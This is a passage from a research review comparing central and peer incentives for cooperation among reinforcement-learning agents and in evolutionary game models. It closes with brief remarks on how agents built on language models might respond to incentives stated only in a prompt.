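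Results were less stable when the planner and the agents learned together. Late in training, the agents' policies sometimes drifted too far from the behaviour the planner had learned about, and performance fell. The researchers restarted the agents every 1,000 episodes to deal with this. A frozen incentive gives independent learners one part of their environment that doesn't change. The test didn't include a peer incentive, so it can't show whether frozen peer payments would work as well.

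### Centralised training is a different comparison

Centralised training does more than change the agents' rewards. Yang and colleagues point out that it lets one party use shared information to update every agent's policy directly, usually for a single team reward. Better experimental results from centralised training therefore don't necessarily show anything about central incentives.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (Akella, 2025) reports a large advantage for centralised training. Three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. Akella compared ordinary independent learning with a method that gave each agent a small neural network, which learned an extra reward from what that agent could observe. The third method was MAPPO, in which agents act separately but train with a shared value estimator that sees the whole state. Each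 method had three training runs of 5,000 episodes.

| Method | Final score | Landmarks covered, out of three |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised training (MAPPO) | 1.92 | 0.273 |
| Independent learning | −23.19 | 0.960 |
| Independent learning with learned shaping | −24.20 | 0.888 |

The environment's own reward can't rise above zero, because it is the negative of the agents' distances from the landmarks, minus one point for each collision. The positive score of 1.92 presumably includes shaping bonuses, since Akella also gave agents 0.5 for each landmark they covered and a further bonus for getting close to a landmark.

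But bonuses applied equally to every method would make the ranking even stranger, because the centralised agents covered fewer landmarks and so would gain less from the coverage bonus. If the coverage figures are averages per step, that bonus over a 25-step episode would be about 3.4 for the centralised agents and 12 for the independent learners. One possible explanation for the ranking is that the three scores don't count the same bonuses. The paper's text gives all three methods the coverage bonus, but its table of settings lists it for only two.

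Akella argues that the centralised agents found a cleverer arrangement that kept total distance low without covering landmarks. That is unlikely, because an agent standing on a landmark has no distance left to reduce. Akella also reports that centralised training and learned shaping differ by 2.84 standard deviations, but the published means and spreads imply about 42. The reported figure seems wrong unless Akella calculated it from other measurements.

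Even consistent scores wouldn't show which approach works better, because the agents share a task in which nobody gains by defecting, they can't transfer reward, and no central designer changes their incentives. The scores only allow a comparison of the two independent methods, in which the learned extra reward brought no improvement.

### When agents can't see who helped them

Many peer incentives depend on one agent recognising that another has cooperated. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), Malenfant and Richards study a game where this is impossible. Two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both agents earn another 1 if both doors are open. To earn the shared reward, the first agent has to drop the key after using it. The second agent may find the key on the floor, but it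 can't tell whether the first has held it.

An agent loses nothing by leaving the key, so the task isn't a social dilemma. It was still too hard for all nine learning algorithms that Malenfant and Richards tried, each with ten training runs. Random play rarely opened both doors, and every trained group did so even less often. Several groups almost stopped dropping the key. Telling agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help.

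When the researchers told each agent its own last action, agents trained with a plain policy gradient opened both doors much more often than random play. They could now connect the shared reward with having dropped the key earlier. The other algorithms in that test, including MAPPO with its central value estimator, still failed.

The successful agents varied a lot between runs. Malenfant and Richards made them more reliable by adding a correction for the other agent's learning. The best version used each agent's own policy as a stand-in for its partner's, so it didn't need access to the partner, but the designer has to separate the shared reward from the individual one. Two versions of LOLA, which uses the partner's policy, reached similar median success rates but were less stable.

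Malenfant and Richards did not test agents that reward each other, so any conclusion about peer incentives is an inference. If the partner drops the key unseen, a LIO agent can't reward it for the drop, and a Reciprocator can't give it credit.

An exchange rule like MATE avoids part of this problem because it responds to how well an agent is doing. The second agent could send a token when it opened its door, without knowing why the key was there. But the shared reward arrives at the same time, so the token would only add to a reward that is already late. A token sent when the agent found the key would arrive sooner, but the agent would send the same token if the key had been there from the start.

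A central designer that sees the whole game could reward an agent immediately for dropping the key. The designer would have to check that the agent had opened its door first, or the agent could earn the bonus repeatedly by picking the key up and dropping it again. Central shaping has this advantage because the designer sees the drop, so a contract could do the same if its enforcer saw it too.

Recognising cooperation is also harder if agents don't know what game they are in. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained independent deep Q-networks in pairs. Each agent could put four coins into a shared pot, which the game multiplied by f and divided equally, so an agent got back f/2 for each coin it contributed. When f is 3.5, an agent gains by contributing. When f is 1.5, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and when f is 0.5, contributing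 leaves the group worse off as well.

When the agents saw only a noisy estimate of f, they cooperated much less, even in games where contributing was the better choice for each of them. Visible reputations raised cooperation again. Under Orzan and colleagues' rule, an agent earns a good reputation by cooperating with agents in good standing and defecting against the rest. The rule applies only when the true f is at least 1, which the agents can't observe. The incentive to cooperate then comes from other agents, but someone who knows whether f is at least 1 has to keep the record of reputations.

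### What imitation models add

Evolutionary game theory offers many more comparisons of central and peer incentives, but its agents don't learn by reinforcement. Each follows a fixed strategy and sometimes copies another agent, usually one that earns more. This copying favours peer punishment in a way that reinforcement learning doesn't. If an agent gives up 1 unit of payoff to take 3 from a defector, it gains 2 relative to that defector, so the defector becomes more likely to copy it. An independent learner that maximises its own reward just loses the 1 unit, unless the punishment changes how others treat it later.

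In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, Han, Duong and Perc (2024) modelled 50 agents playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Some cooperators also gave up 1 unit of payoff either to punish a defector or to reward another cooperator. In most settings, punishment led to more cooperation than reward but lower welfare. They measured welfare as total payoff after counting all incentives and the payoff given up to provide them, not just extrinsic reward.

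The result follows from how incentives change the population's total payoff. If giving an incentive lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and changes the other agent's by 3, each reward raises the total by 2 and each punishment lowers it by 4. Stronger punishment tended to increase cooperation but usually lowered welfare.

Punishment, however, withstands second-order free-riding better than reward does. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model to show how much agents lose by giving incentives. If each incentive reduces the giver's payoff by ε and a share y of agents defect, a punisher earns εy less than a cooperator who gives no incentives, and a rewarder earns ε(1 − y) less. When ε is 0.6 and 10% of agents defect, the punisher earns 0.06 less and the rewarder 0.54 less. As cooperation spreads, agents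 therefore have less reason to stop punishing and more reason to stop rewarding.

An institution avoids second-order free-riding by supplying the incentives itself, although somebody has to fund it. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of population and institutional rewards in public goods games* (Hua and Liu, 2023), every agent pays into a reward fund, even if nobody earns a reward. In one example with groups of five, contributing costs 1 and adds 3 to a pot that everyone shares. Each agent also pays 1 into the fund, which pays back half of what it collects. This keeps everyone contributing, because a contributor loses 0.4 on the public good but receives a reward of 0.5. Each agent ends up with 1.5, compared with 2 if everyone had contributed without the fund and 0 if nobody had.

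The institution in Hua and Liu's model raises rewards when cooperation falls and lowers them when it rises, much like a planning agent. With a smaller fund, the rewards can stop changing before everyone cooperates. In an example where each agent pays 0.2, the rewards stop changing once two-thirds of the agents cooperate, so cooperation stays at that level.

Raising rewards to get more cooperation can also lower total welfare. Han and colleagues consider an institution that spends 1 for every 0.7 that reaches a cooperator. Welfare was highest with a reward of about 1.2, when only about half the agents cooperated. Each act of cooperation adds 1 to the total payoff, but a reward of 1.2 wastes about 0.51, so by a rough calculation the population gains about 0.24 per agent when half cooperate. A reward of 2 wastes about 0.86, so the gain would be only 0.14 per agent even if everybody cooperated.

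When spending was equally efficient, institutional rewards and fines produced the same amount of cooperation, but rewards gave positive welfare in far more settings. A reward passes money to an agent, while a fine in this model destroys the money it takes. Returning the fines to the agents, as a budget-balanced planner would, should remove much of the difference in welfare.

### Combining central and peer incentives

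A designer could also support the agents that enforce cooperation. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with 10,000 agents on a grid, each playing against its four neighbours. The population began with equal numbers of plain cooperators, defectors, cooperators that punish and cooperators that reward. An institution could then raise or lower every payoff by 1 for whichever types it chose.

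Rewarding the two kinds of enforcer produced the most cooperation of any reward policy, whereas rewarding only plain cooperators had almost no effect. When the institution fined both kinds of enforcer, cooperation nearly disappeared because the fines removed the agents that kept defectors in check. Peer incentives also had to be strong. When giving an incentive lowered an agent's own payoff by 0.6, cooperation died out under every policy if the incentive changed the other agent's payoff by only 0.4 or 1. The choice of policy mattered when the effect was 3, but even the best policy based on fines kept less than a third of the initial cooperation.

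Rewarding plain cooperators probably had a weak effect because the reward was too small. In the grid game, the payoffs are 3, 0, 5 and 1, so an agent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator, and a reward of 1 covers only half of that. In a separate calculation without a grid, the same reward seems to have exactly cancelled the gain from defecting, and the population did move towards cooperation. In the grid game, a reward above 2 would make plain cooperation better than defection whatever a neighbour did, at least without peer incentives.

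Two of the grid results also conflict, so at least one needs checking. Agents in this model respond only to differences in payoff, so taking 1 from everyone except plain cooperators should have the same effect as giving 1 to plain cooperators alone. Yet Nguyen and colleagues report that the penalty raised cooperation well above the level without an institution and the reward did not.

Applying the same idea to reinforcement learners would create another problem. In the grid model, the institution rewards punishers whether or not they have anyone to punish. If a designer instead added 1 to a learner's reward for each punishment, and punishing subtracted 0.6, the learner would gain 0.4 each time and have an incentive to keep some agents defecting. The designer could avoid this by rewarding punishment only when it reduces defection, but would then need to predict how the other agents learn,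 as MetaGrad does.

### Agents that read about an incentive

For agents built on language models, it matters whether the incentive changes the model's weights or only its prompt. If training updates the weights using the payments the agent receives, the agent is an independent learner in the same sense as the agents in Cleanup. If the agent only reads in its prompt that defecting carries a fine, it might cooperate at once because it understands the rule, or it might ignore a fine that a reinforcement learner would eventually learn to avoid. Some agents fall between these cases. They use a record of earlier payments to adjust within a conversation, but lose what they learned when the record is gone.

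A prompt-only test can show whether a model accepts a contract or responds to a threatened fine, but not whether cooperation would last through training, when each agent has thousands of chances to discover that a different behavior earns more reward.
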